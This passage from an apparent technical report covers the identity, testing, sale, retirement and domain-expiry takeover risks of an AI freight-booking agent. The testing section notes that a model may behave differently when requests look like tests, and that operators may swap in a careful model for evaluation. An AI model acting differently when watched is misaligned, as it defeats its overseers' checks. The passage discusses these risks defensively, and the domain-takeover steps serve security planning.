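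| 300 completed live bookings with no broken promise | Up to five containers each, within the full credit limit |
| Two weeks with no broken promise | Any size, within the full credit limit |

The terminal can't check whether the agent used a slot or cancelled it in time until the slot's date has passed. Its software can check every booking for duplicates and credit breaches immediately. Two weeks at 12 bookings an hour gives 4,032 bookings. If the agent breaks no promises in any of them, its failure rate is probably below 0.08%.

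The companies should agree on the number of trials beforehand and count all of them. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 1-in-20 chance of passing 300 trials in a row, so a firm that could restart the test after each failure would eventually pass. If the agent exceeds the credit limit in live use, the terminal should return to the first stage and ask the firm to restore the old model.

### Failures the tests can miss

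A model that makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 bookings has a 74% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. At 12 bookings an hour, it would make such a mistake about every three and a half days. The firm can improve its chances of catching these mistakes by testing unusual situations, such as a port closure or a malicious message. The terminal should also have its own software reject any booking above the credit limit, so that this promise doesn't depend on the model.

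Kaplan warns that any behavioral measurement can fail if the model acts differently when a question looks like a test. In that study, answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted at least as much as answers to the others, but Kaplan could not rule out the problem. The firm can make its scenarios harder to recognize as tests by building them from past booking requests.

The terminal can also check a random sample of small live bookings by hand. If the agent makes 288 a day and the terminal checks 5% of them, that is about 14 checks a day. A model that breaks a promise in 1% of its bookings would be caught about once a week.

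A dishonest operator could send test requests to a careful model and real bookings to a cheaper one. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues say a provider could similarly learn to recognize the one-letter query their own method uses and answer it consistently.

Tests can also examine a different system from the one customers use, even when nobody intends to deceive. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behavior from GPT-4o through the API as through the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI offers that API version for evaluating the website's model. Testers should therefore access the model the same way an ordinary customer does, with the same kind of account.

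The terminal could compare fingerprints from the test answers with those from the live messages, or ask for an attestation of the model that handled each booking. If neither is practical, it should rely mainly on completed live bookings. It should also continue its random checks after restoring the limits, because the operator could switch models on the day the checks end.

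## Recording transfers, mergers, successors and retirements

On day 240 the freight firm sells the booking service to another company. Suppose the agent has by then reserved 60 slots whose dates have not yet come, and the firm owes the terminal $18,000. Four things can pass to the buyer, each with or without the others:

| What can pass | How it passes | If the two companies leave it out |
|---|---|---|
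| Signing key | The buyer creates a key and the firm authorizes it | The buyer can't sign as the agent |
| Identifier | The firm hands over control of the record | The agent starts under a new name, and the terminal treats it as a stranger |
| Customer record | The terminal links the old account to the new owner | The buyer has to prepay |
| Open promises | The buyer takes over the 60 slots and perhaps the debt | The firm is still responsible for the slots but no longer runs the agent that could cancel them |

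The quickest but worst way for the freight firm to sell the service is to give the buyer a copy of the agent's private key. The agent keeps booking and its signatures remain valid, but both companies can now sign as the agent, and no registry records the sale. The terminal therefore sends its next bill to the freight firm, which replies that it no longer runs the service.

### How company and research registries record an ending

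An LEI record has one status for the company and another for the registration of its code. The Research Organization Registry (ROR), which gives identifiers to universities and other research bodies, gives each record a single status. The table follows the definitions in GLEIF's *Level 1 Data* and ROR's *2022-12-01 Organization status changes* (2022).

| What happened | LEI record | ROR record |
|---|---|---|
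| Still operating | ACTIVE, ISSUED | active |
| Closed | INACTIVE, RETIRED | inactive |
| Continued by another organization | INACTIVE, with a successor | inactive, with a Successor link |
| Registered twice | DUPLICATE | withdrawn |
| Registered in error | ANNULLED | withdrawn |
| Did not renew, and no public source shows that it closed | LAPSED | No equivalent |

The last row is useful for agents because an operator that stops answering has not necessarily retired its agent. The LEI status TRANSFERRED means that a different LEI issuer now manages the record, though it is easy to misread as meaning that somebody bought the company. GLEIF (2025) lists it among the statuses that issuers keep internal.

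For a real merger, take the Swiss banks UBS AG and Credit Suisse AG. UBS AG absorbed Credit Suisse AG on May 31, 2024, and took over its rights and obligations. Under GLEIF's format, the record of Credit Suisse AG should then contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| LEI | ANGGYXNX0JLX3X63JN86 |
| EntityStatus | INACTIVE |
| RegistrationStatus | RETIRED |
| SuccessorEntity | BFM8T61CT2L1QCEMIK50 (UBS AG) |
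| LegalEntityEventType | Probably MERGERS_AND_ACQUISITIONS |
| LegalEntityEventEffectiveDate | May 31, 2024 |
| LegalEntityEventRecordedDate | The day the event entered the LEI system |
| ValidationDocuments | The type of evidence, such as REGULATORY_FILING |

The two statuses alone don't distinguish this merger from a closure. GLEIF has deprecated its separate MERGED status, and *Level 1 Data* still defines RETIRED as only for companies that ended without a merger. A counterparty therefore has to read the successor field, which GLEIF's public search page labels "Replaced By".

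None of this would reveal the sale on day 240. The freight firm sells off one service but stays in business, so its LEI record remains ACTIVE and ISSUED. Until somebody updates the owner field in Hood's design, the terminal's lookup will show the freight firm in good standing, although the firm no longer runs the agent.

ORCID, which gives identifiers to researchers, has a researcher with duplicate records merge them by proving control of both and choosing one to keep. The discarded identifier then leads to the remaining record, and the discarded record's contents disappear. Agents need a stricter rule, because an operator could use such a merger to hide a bad history. A DOI, the usual identifier for a publication, stays the same when the publisher moves the item to a new web address. If the publisher withdraws the item, the DOI should lead to a page that describes the item and explains its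 absence.

### Selling an agent that has a DID or a registry record

The booking agent's DID, did:web:booking.freight.example, contains the firm's domain. The firm will probably keep that domain for its other business, so the buyer needs a new DID for the agent. With a DID method that doesn't depend on a domain, the buyer could keep the old one. The terminal would then see a key change and, if the firm also updated the controller field, the buyer's own DID. W3C's format has no field for a successor. Its "alsoKnownAs" field is for stating that two identifiers refer to the same subject, not that one has replaced the other.

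Drake's registry forbids transferring an identifier, but the identifier belongs to the agent, not its owner, so a sale leaves it unchanged. With authorization from the firm's key, the buyer's security token replaces the firm's, just as a new token replaces a broken one. In both cases, the record shows the terminal only a new key and perhaps the date control last changed. It doesn't name the buyer.

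The firm could also hand the buyer the physical token, which would leave the record unchanged. Drake offers an irreversible lock that ties an identity to one device, and a locked identity could be sold only this way.

### ERC-8004: the identity is a token

Under ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, each agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell. The original version of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) listed ownership and transfer by token only as a possible future direction.

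Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026) explains that each agent has two blockchain addresses. The owner address holds the token and administers the record, while the agent wallet signs the agent's daily messages. On day 240 a sale would proceed as follows:

1. The firm sends the token to the buyer's address, and the blockchain logs the transfer.
2. The contract automatically clears the agent wallet. Until the buyer acts, the agent has no authorized signer.
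3. The buyer names a new wallet, whose key must sign its consent.
4. The buyer can replace the file that gives the agent's name and services. The log keeps the addresses of all earlier files.

The agent's number stays the same, and so does the feedback attached to it.

Clearing the wallet is a good rule because a terminal that checks signatures against that field will detect the sale. But it works only if the token moves, so the contract detects nothing if the firm hands over the private key of the owner address or sells the subsidiary that holds it. A firm might also move the token between two of its own addresses, which would cause a false alarm. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* also describes platforms that register identities and distribute them to others, so a logged transfer may be a delivery rather than a change of operator.

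The draft *ERC-8217* (Makeig, 2026) lets an outside token, account or contract control an agent's identity. The terminal would then also have to check who controls that object.

Quicknode advises basing trust in an agent on its reputation and validation record after a transfer to a hostile owner. This is weak advice, since a bad buyer may have bought the agent to get that record and may not even have the system that produced it. According to another proposal on Ethereum's standards site, ordinary tokens are a poor way to transfer an agent's private model and memory. Suzuki observes that ERC-8004 places an agent's declared identity in its description file, not in its computation.

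*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, blocks every transfer. According to Quicknode, ERC-8004 rejected non-transferable tokens because some transfers are legitimate, such as when one company acquires another's agent. A ban would also encourage owners to sell the private key instead, which leaves no trace.

### A successor entry for day 240

Since none of these schemes records everything the terminal needs, the two companies can add a successor entry to the agent's version log:

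| Field | Entry for day 240 |
|---|---|
| Old identifier | did:web:booking.freight.example, which makes no new bookings after the sale |
| New identifier | did:web:booking.buyer.example |
| Event | Sale of the service. The seller stays in business |
| Dates | Announced on day 226, effective and recorded on day 240 |
| Status | In progress until day 240, then completed |
| Responsible company | The freight firm's LEI for earlier bookings, the buyer's LEI for later ones |
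| What passes | Instructions, tools, memory and the 60 reserved slots |
| What does not pass | The $18,000 debt, the officer's spending authority and the firm's cargo insurance |
| System at handover | Hash of the latest version entry |
| Evidence | Reference number of the sale contract |
| Signatures | Both companies, and the agent's old and new keys |

The entry lists the announcement, effective and recording dates separately, so the terminal can detect a late filing. The debt stays with the freight firm because most legal systems don't let a debtor transfer a debt without the creditor's consent. If the terminal prefers to collect from the buyer, it can give that consent by signing the entry too.

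All four signatures should cover the same text, including a fresh random number from the log's operator so that nobody can reuse an old signature. Drake similarly requires the old and new keys to sign one challenge when an identity moves to a stronger class of hardware. This proves control of both keys but not who operates them, so the company signatures are needed to show that. If the agent's old key were enough, the thief on day 150 could have signed a sale of the agent to an accomplice.

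With this entry, the terminal can honor the 60 slots and, if the buyer hasn't changed the system, treat the past bookings as evidence about it. The terminal should check the buyer's own finances before offering credit.

### Splits and mergers

Suppose that on day 300 the buyer splits the agent in two, one for container slots and one for truck appointments. The LEI format originally allowed only one successor, but since version 3.0 it has allowed any number, according to GLEIF's *LEI-CDF Version 3.1* (2021). Version 3.0 also added event types such as DEMERGER, SPINOFF and BREAKUP.

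Besides listing the successors, the entry should divide the credit limit between the two agents, as the firm would between two running copies, and assign every open booking to exactly one of them. The terminal's software can check that the shares add up to no more than the original limit and that no booking is missing or appears twice.

The entry must also state whether the old identifier remains in use. ROR defines a successor as an organization that continues the work of one that has become inactive. That definition fits a breakup, but not a spin-off in which the original agent keeps booking containers.

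In a merger, a buyer whose agent has a poor record may be tempted to retire it into the other company's well-regarded agent to escape that record. The merger entry should list both old identifiers, and the terminal should keep both histories. If the well-regarded system survives, the other agent's duplicate bookings are weak evidence about future behavior, but its unpaid bills still count against the company.

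### Two claimants, or a seller that can't sign

ROR doesn't always add successor and predecessor links in pairs. This does little harm in a registry with its own curators, but it would be dangerous where operators write their own records, since anyone could claim to be the successor of a trusted agent. ERC-8004 has a similar weakness. An agent's file can list its identities on other blockchains, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* describes these links as self-declared and unverified. The terminal should treat a one-sided link as an unverified claim.

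Two claimants may both have the freight firm's signature, perhaps because the firm sold the service twice or a departing manager signed without permission. A log can prove which entry came first, but not who bought the service. An announcement period makes such disputes easier to catch before money is at stake. GLEIF's format marks an event as in progress, completed, or withdrawn or cancelled. An entry filed on day 226 would give a rival buyer two weeks to object.

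If the dispute is still open on day 240, the terminal shouldn't choose between the claimants. It can honor the existing slots, leave the history with the old identifier and accept only prepaid bookings from either of them until the firm or a court settles the matter.

Sometimes the old firm can't sign because it has dissolved or its recovery plan has failed. In GLEIF's format, each event in an LEI record needs a type of supporting document, such as an accounts filing, a regulatory filing or a contract, and can include a reference to the document itself. A successor entry could likewise mark the firm's signature as unavailable and cite the appointment of an insolvency administrator, who signs instead. The terminal would link the two histories but decide on credit anew.

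Drake's registry has no such route. If the firm has lost its last key, the buyer needs a new identifier, and nobody can retire the old one. Its record stays marked as operational, so records of agents that no longer exist will build up in the registry over the years.

### Retirement on day 400

The new owner could retire the agent by switching it off, but the terminal would then have to guess whether it had failed or gone for good. A proper retirement takes six steps:

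1. **Notice.** On day 386 the owner announces the date, and the agent stops reserving slots for later than day 400.
2. **Settlement.** The agent uses or cancels its remaining slots, and the owner pays the final bill.
3. **Final statement.** On day 400 the agent's key signs a statement with the number of the last booking, a hash of the full booking list, the words "no successor" and an address for claims.
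4. **Revocation.** The owner cancels the agent's access tokens and any delegations to running copies, and asks the insurer and evaluators to revoke their credentials.
5. **Deactivation.** The owner closes the identifier and waits for confirmation.
6. **Destruction of keys.** The owner destroys the private keys, including reserves and backups.

The order matters because the agent can't sign a valid final statement after deactivation, and most schemes need a working key for the deactivation itself. If somebody later finds a forgotten backup of the key and signs a booking dated day 395, the terminal can reject the booking because it isn't on the booking list.

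How much remains visible afterwards depends on the scheme:

| Scheme | How the owner retires the agent | What a counterparty can still find |
|---|---|---|
| did:key | It can't. The DID is the key | The same key, with no sign of retirement |
| did:web | Deletes the document | Nothing, which looks the same as a broken website |
| did:webvh | Adds a final log entry marked as deactivated | Earlier keys, as long as somebody hosts the log |
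| KERI | Rotates to an empty list of next keys | The whole key event log, from anyone who has a copy |
| Agent Identity Registry | Signs a decommissioning request, which disables all keys and is irreversible | The record and its past keys, permanently |
| ERC-8004 | Clears the agent wallet and publishes a final description file | The token, its feedback and the log of changes |

Quicknode's description of ERC-8004 doesn't mention a retired status, so a cleared wallet could mean either that the agent was retired or that its sale is unfinished. The Concordium blockchain has its own version of the registry, which adds an agent status and an operation for revoking an agent.

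The did:web row matters most for the booking agent. Suppose the terminal claims on day 430 that the agent left a slot unused on day 398. To prove that the agent made the booking, the terminal needs the public key and evidence that the key was valid at the time. If the owner has deleted the document, the terminal has only its own copy, which the owner can dispute. The owner should therefore leave the document online, marked as retired. The record should also give retirement as the reason for revoking the key, because a revocation for theft would cast doubt on recent signatures.

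ROR lost some old records because it took its early data from another registry, GRID, which sometimes dropped organizations. *ROR Identifiers That Have Disappeared* describes an identifier that GRID discontinued in March 2021. It still appeared in the description of a dataset in the Dryad repository but no longer led anywhere. In December 2022 ROR (2022) restored the missing records. By then it listed 103,047 organizations, of which 103 were inactive and 9 withdrawn.

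ROR's search now returns only active organizations by default, but anyone who looks up a specific identifier gets the record whatever its status. A directory of agents should do the same, so that a firm looking for a new booking agent doesn't see retired ones, but a terminal with an old invoice can still find the retired agent's record.

The archive should contain the key history, the version and successor entries, the revocation records and the final statement. The freight firm's old identifier should still lead to the buyer's, and from there to the notice of retirement. The terminal should also keep its own copies for as long as either side can sue, which is six years for an ordinary contract in England.

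## Preventing expired or reused identifiers from being taken over

The agent's last owner has to keep paying for the domain buyer.example to keep the retirement notice online for six years. If the owner stops paying, a stranger can eventually register the domain and control every name under it, including booking.buyer.example. The stranger can then publish a new document for did:web:booking.buyer.example that lists their own key and leaves out the retirement notice.

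Phone numbers, email addresses and repository names carry the same risk. An identifier lapses, somebody else obtains it, and whoever stored it continues to accept it. The attacker doesn't have to steal a key or break cryptography.

### From a missed renewal to a replaced document

PyPI, the public registry of Python software packages, had to learn how domains expire because its users' accounts depend on email addresses. The stages below follow PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025). Suppose the registration of buyer.example runs out on day 500:

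1. **Day 500.** The renewal fails because the company's payment card has expired. The reminders go to an employee who has left.
2. **Days 500 to 545.** The owner can still renew at the normal price. Some registrars allow less than 45 days for this, or none.
3. **Days 545 to 575.** In this redemption period, the owner can recover the domain for a fee of roughly $70 to $200 or more.
4. **Days 575 to 580.** The domain awaits deletion.
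5. **Day 580.** A stranger registers it and obtains a website certificate. The certification authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain, which the stranger now does.
6. **Day 581.** The stranger publishes the new DID document.
7. **Day 582.** The stranger sends the terminal a booking in the agent's name. The terminal's software downloads the document, finds the stranger's key and accepts the signature.

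The last step works only if the terminal still accepts the identifier. This could happen if its staff settled the final bill on day 400 but left the DID on the list of agents that may book on credit.

Anyone who follows the freight firm's old identifier from an old invoice also reaches the stranger's document, because that identifier's successor entry points to the buyer's identifier. With did:webvh, the stranger would also need one of the agent's update keys to add a valid log entry, but could still take the old log offline without one.

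### Former holders and new holders

A lapsed name can also leave too much power with its former holder. Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, use the word "zombie" for a link that stays valid after the person who created it has lost the domain. They measured three systems that rely on domain names:

| System | Links examined | Share that were zombies | How long zombies last |
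|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificates for newly registered domains | 52.2 million | About 2.7% | A median of 75 days |
| Ethereum Name Service, which links domains to cryptocurrency wallets (blockchain records only) | 1,882 | 24% | Indefinitely. Nobody had ever cleared one |
| Maven Central, where Java developers publish packages under their domain names | 31,853 | 15% | Indefinitely |

Certificates do better because they expire, while the other two systems check the domain only once. Revocation made little difference, since certification authorities never revoked 96% of the zombie certificates. The 2.7% is probably too high for the web as a whole, because new domains are unusually short-lived. The method also misses domains that are sold, because a sale doesn't reset the registration date.

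In Maven Central, 547 namespaces received new packages after their domain's original registration ended. In 214 of them, publishing continued after somebody had registered the domain again. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues haven't established who published these packages or whether any were malicious. A former owner who still has the account could be releasing ordinary updates.

The main recommendation is to check the domain every time someone uses the link. A newer Ethereum Name Service method does this and leaves no stale links.

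For the booking agent, this solves only half of the problem. The terminal already downloads the current did:web document for each booking, so control passes from the former owner to the stranger as soon as the domain changes hands. To stop the stranger from using the old agent's credit, the terminal has to compare the new document with something it saved earlier. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues also recommend using a separate key to protect whatever the name gives access to.

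### Phone numbers, email addresses and company logins

In *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers*, Lee and Narayanan (2021) sampled 259 phone numbers that looked recycled and that two large US carriers were offering to new subscribers. They found that 171 were still linked to accounts at popular websites, and 100 matched leaked login details. To check this selection, they searched for people connected with the numbers and found some for 66% of those that looked recycled, compared with 37% of those that looked unused. Their article *Phone number recycling creates serious security and privacy risks* cites a US government figure of 35 million disconnected numbers a year, most of which are later reassigned to new subscribers.

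When the terminal receives an unsigned key change, it calls the number in the contract to confirm it. If the firm gave up that number two years ago, the terminal could be asking a stranger to confirm the change. An escrow company that confirms recovery requests by phone has the same weakness.

Many services send password resets by email, so whoever controls an address's domain can receive them. Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, collected the email domains of the people who maintained 1.63 million JavaScript packages. A bulk search of about 93,000 domains listed 5,346 as for sale, but a manual check of those confirmed only 2,818 maintainers' domains. An attacker who bought them could have tried to take over 8,494 packages, though two-factor authentication would have blocked a simple password reset. The figures are five years old and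 count opportunities for takeover rather than actual attacks.

Company logins can fail in the same way. Truffle Security's *Millions at Risk Due to Google's OAuth Flaw* describes how a researcher bought a failed startup's domain and recreated its employees' email accounts. The researcher could then use "Sign in with Google" to open the former employees' accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion, Zoom and several personnel systems. Google at first replied that this was "working as intended". The researcher could not access the old emails, according to SecurityWeek's *Google OAuth Flaw Leads to Account Takeover When Domain Ownership Changes*.

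A lapsed domain may be more dangerous to an operator whose agent is still working than to one that has retired its agent. Suppose a firm rebrands and drops its old domain, forgetting that its administrator logs in to the signing service with an email address at that domain. Whoever buys the domain may be able to reset the login and sign with the agent's genuine key. The terminal would then receive the right name and a signature from the right key.

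### Reused names for tool servers

The booking agent may also depend on names that other people control. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and public registries list programs, called MCP servers, that provide these tools. If the agent looks up port charges through an MCP server, anyone who takes over that server's name can send the agent false charges.

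In mid-2025 Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries. Most of the registries only point to code on GitHub, which leaves two openings:

- **Deleted accounts.** GitHub lets anyone register a deleted account's name after 90 days. Of 1,379 dead links, 212 led to account names that were available again. An attacker could register one, recreate the repository and appear in the registry as the original developer.
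- **Renamed accounts.** GitHub redirects visitors from the old name to the new one, but only until somebody registers the old name and recreates the repository there. The registries listed 304 servers exposed in this way.

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry and found 2,548 whose code repositories no longer existed. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a customer's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

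*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 snapshots of the registry taken over 89 days. Names disappeared and came back 778 times. The entry had changed in 43 of these cases, and the description had changed in 12. Brief faults in the registry or the data collection probably caused most of the other disappearances.

The registry ties 71.8% of its names to GitHub accounts and the rest to domains, so a stranger can't simply claim a missing name. This protection depends on the owner keeping control of the account or domain, which Bharti had no ownership data to check. None of the three studies documents a takeover of a server's name.

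### What package registries have changed

PyPI now checks its users' email domains every day. When a domain enters the redemption period, PyPI stops treating addresses at that domain as verified and stops sending them password resets. It had withdrawn verification from more than 1,800 addresses by August 2025. Accounts active since the start of 2024 also need a second factor to log in.

PyPI ignores a domain that changes hands without expiring, because it assumes that both parties agreed to the transfer. But the buyer may still be malicious, and an expiry check won't catch that. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues cite a case from 2026 in which somebody bought a company whose plugins for WordPress websites had more than 20,000 active installations, then added a backdoor to new versions.

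Maven Central's operator said in 2024 that it had disabled accounts with expired domains, and it reviews claims to existing namespaces by hand. Releases were still being published under some zombie namespaces in 2026, so the operator probably missed some accounts with expired domains.

### Comparing the defenses

| Defense | How it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Never reassign a name | No stranger can register it | A thief who has the key can still use the name |
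| Compute the name from a key | A stranger's key doesn't fit the name | The owner may lose the name along with the key |
| Quarantine a lapsed name | The owner and customers have time to react | Some customers keep old names for longer than any practical quarantine |
| Pin the key as well as the name | The stranger's key differs from the saved one | New customers have no saved key, and staff may approve a false change |
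| Monitor renewals | The owner can renew, or customers can suspend the name | Sales and break-ins at the registrar |
| Check the registration date | A new date reveals that the domain lapsed | Sales again, and domains whose registries publish no dates |

**Never reassigning names** works best when nobody wants a particular one. Drake's registry picks its identifiers at random from about 3.8 × 10²⁵ strings of consonants, so it never needs to reuse one. Agents can also have a readable nickname, called a handle, which stays reserved for the same agent if it lapses. If somebody successfully disputes a handle, the registry retires it permanently instead of giving it to the winner, so there is little profit in registering other people's names. Customers must still store the permanent identifier in long-term records, because a retired handle no longer points to an agent.

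This rule would not have helped on day 150, because the thief had the agent's key and didn't need to register anything. No registrar can restore a name computed from a key, however, if the owner loses the keys.

A quarantine on expired identifiers would have to be very long to cover every old record. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes an analytics service that closed in 2014. Criminals later registered its expired domain and used it to steal card details from customers of more than 40 online shops that still loaded code from it. The report on that campaign came out in 2022, eight years after the service closed, and no commercial registry is likely to hold a name back that long.

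**Pinning** is awkward with did:web, which has no signed key changes, so the terminal has to call somebody about every new key.

Monitoring renewals doesn't protect the registrar account. *Domijn* (2026), a study of this risk, describes the registrar's web portal as crucial to a domain's security. When attackers took perl.com, they moved it to another registrar and extended its registration to 2029, according to Zahan and colleagues. A monitor that checked only the expiry date would have found no problem.

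### When each defense would stop the attack

The next table returns to buyer.example, which the stranger registers on day 580. It considers each defense on its own.

| Day | Defense | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | The terminal removes the retired DID from its credit list | The booking on day 582 fails, whoever owns the domain |
| 470 | A monitor warns the owner 30 days before expiry | The owner renews, and the stranger never gets the domain |
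| 545 | The terminal's daily check finds the domain in redemption | The terminal suspends the identifier 35 days before the stranger can register the domain |
| 580 | The registry never reassigns names | The stranger's registration fails |
| 580 | The registry holds lapsed names for a further year | The stranger has to wait until day 945, and can then proceed |
| 582 | The terminal compares the key with the one it saved | The terminal holds the booking and calls the owner |
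| 582 | The terminal checks the registration date | Day 580 is later than day 240, when it opened the account under this identifier, so it rejects the booking |
| 582 | The identifier comes from a key or a signed creation record | The stranger's document doesn't fit the identifier, so the terminal rejects it |

Removing the DID on day 400 takes the least work and doesn't depend on anyone else, but the terminal can't do this for an agent that is still working. There, I would combine the saved key with the registration date, because the date doesn't rely on a phone call and checking the key also detects a stranger who bought the domain without it lapsing first.

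How often the terminal checks the domain also matters. Redemption and deletion together take 35 days, so a terminal that checks every 30 days will always check during that period. One that checks every 90 days has only a 39% chance of doing so. If the terminal also saves the registration date, a later check can still reveal that the domain was registered again, but the first false bookings may already have been made. Some country domains follow different schedules, and some, such as Germany's .de, don't publish registration dates through the standard lookup service.

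Suppose instead that an honest company registers buyer.example on day 580 and starts its own booking agent there. If the former owner obtained a 90-day certificate on day 500, that certificate remains valid until day 590. For those ten days, anyone who had the certificate's private key and could redirect the terminal's connection could impersonate the new company. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found 7,300 certificates that servers were still presenting after someone else had registered the domain. The certificate industry will limit new certificates to 47 days by 2029. A certificate obtained on day 500 would then expire on day 547, well before the domain became available.

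### Checks for operators, registries and counterparties

**Operators**

- Renew the domain for as long as customers may hold records that name the agent. Several years' renewal paid in advance costs little compared with a disputed bill.
- Give the registrar a contact address at a different domain, and protect the account with a second factor. Otherwise a lapse can also cut off the renewal reminders.
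- Before dropping a domain or phone number, list every login and recovery procedure that uses it. The signing service, hosting company and escrow company come first.
- After renaming a code-hosting account, register the old name again as a placeholder if the host allows it.

**Registries**

- Never give a retired agent's identifier to another agent. If names have to be reusable, quarantine them for longer than any certificate or credential that depends on them.
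- Repeat the check of domain control regularly, and mark an entry as unverified when its domain enters redemption.
- Store a hosting platform's internal account number as well as the account name, because a new holder of the same name normally gets a new number.
- Ask customers to consent again when a server moves to another host, as Kraishan recommends.

**Counterparties**

- Close the account and remove the identifier on the day an agent retires.
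- Save the key and the domain's registration date with each identifier. Hold new bookings if the date moves forward or the key changes without authorization.
- Look up the domain at least every 30 days, and before any unusually large booking.
- Confirm the phone numbers in the contract once a year. During a call about a key change, ask for something a new subscriber wouldn't know, such as the amount of the last invoice.
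- For outside tools, save the host name and the hash of the software package, and have a person review any change before the agent uses the tool again.
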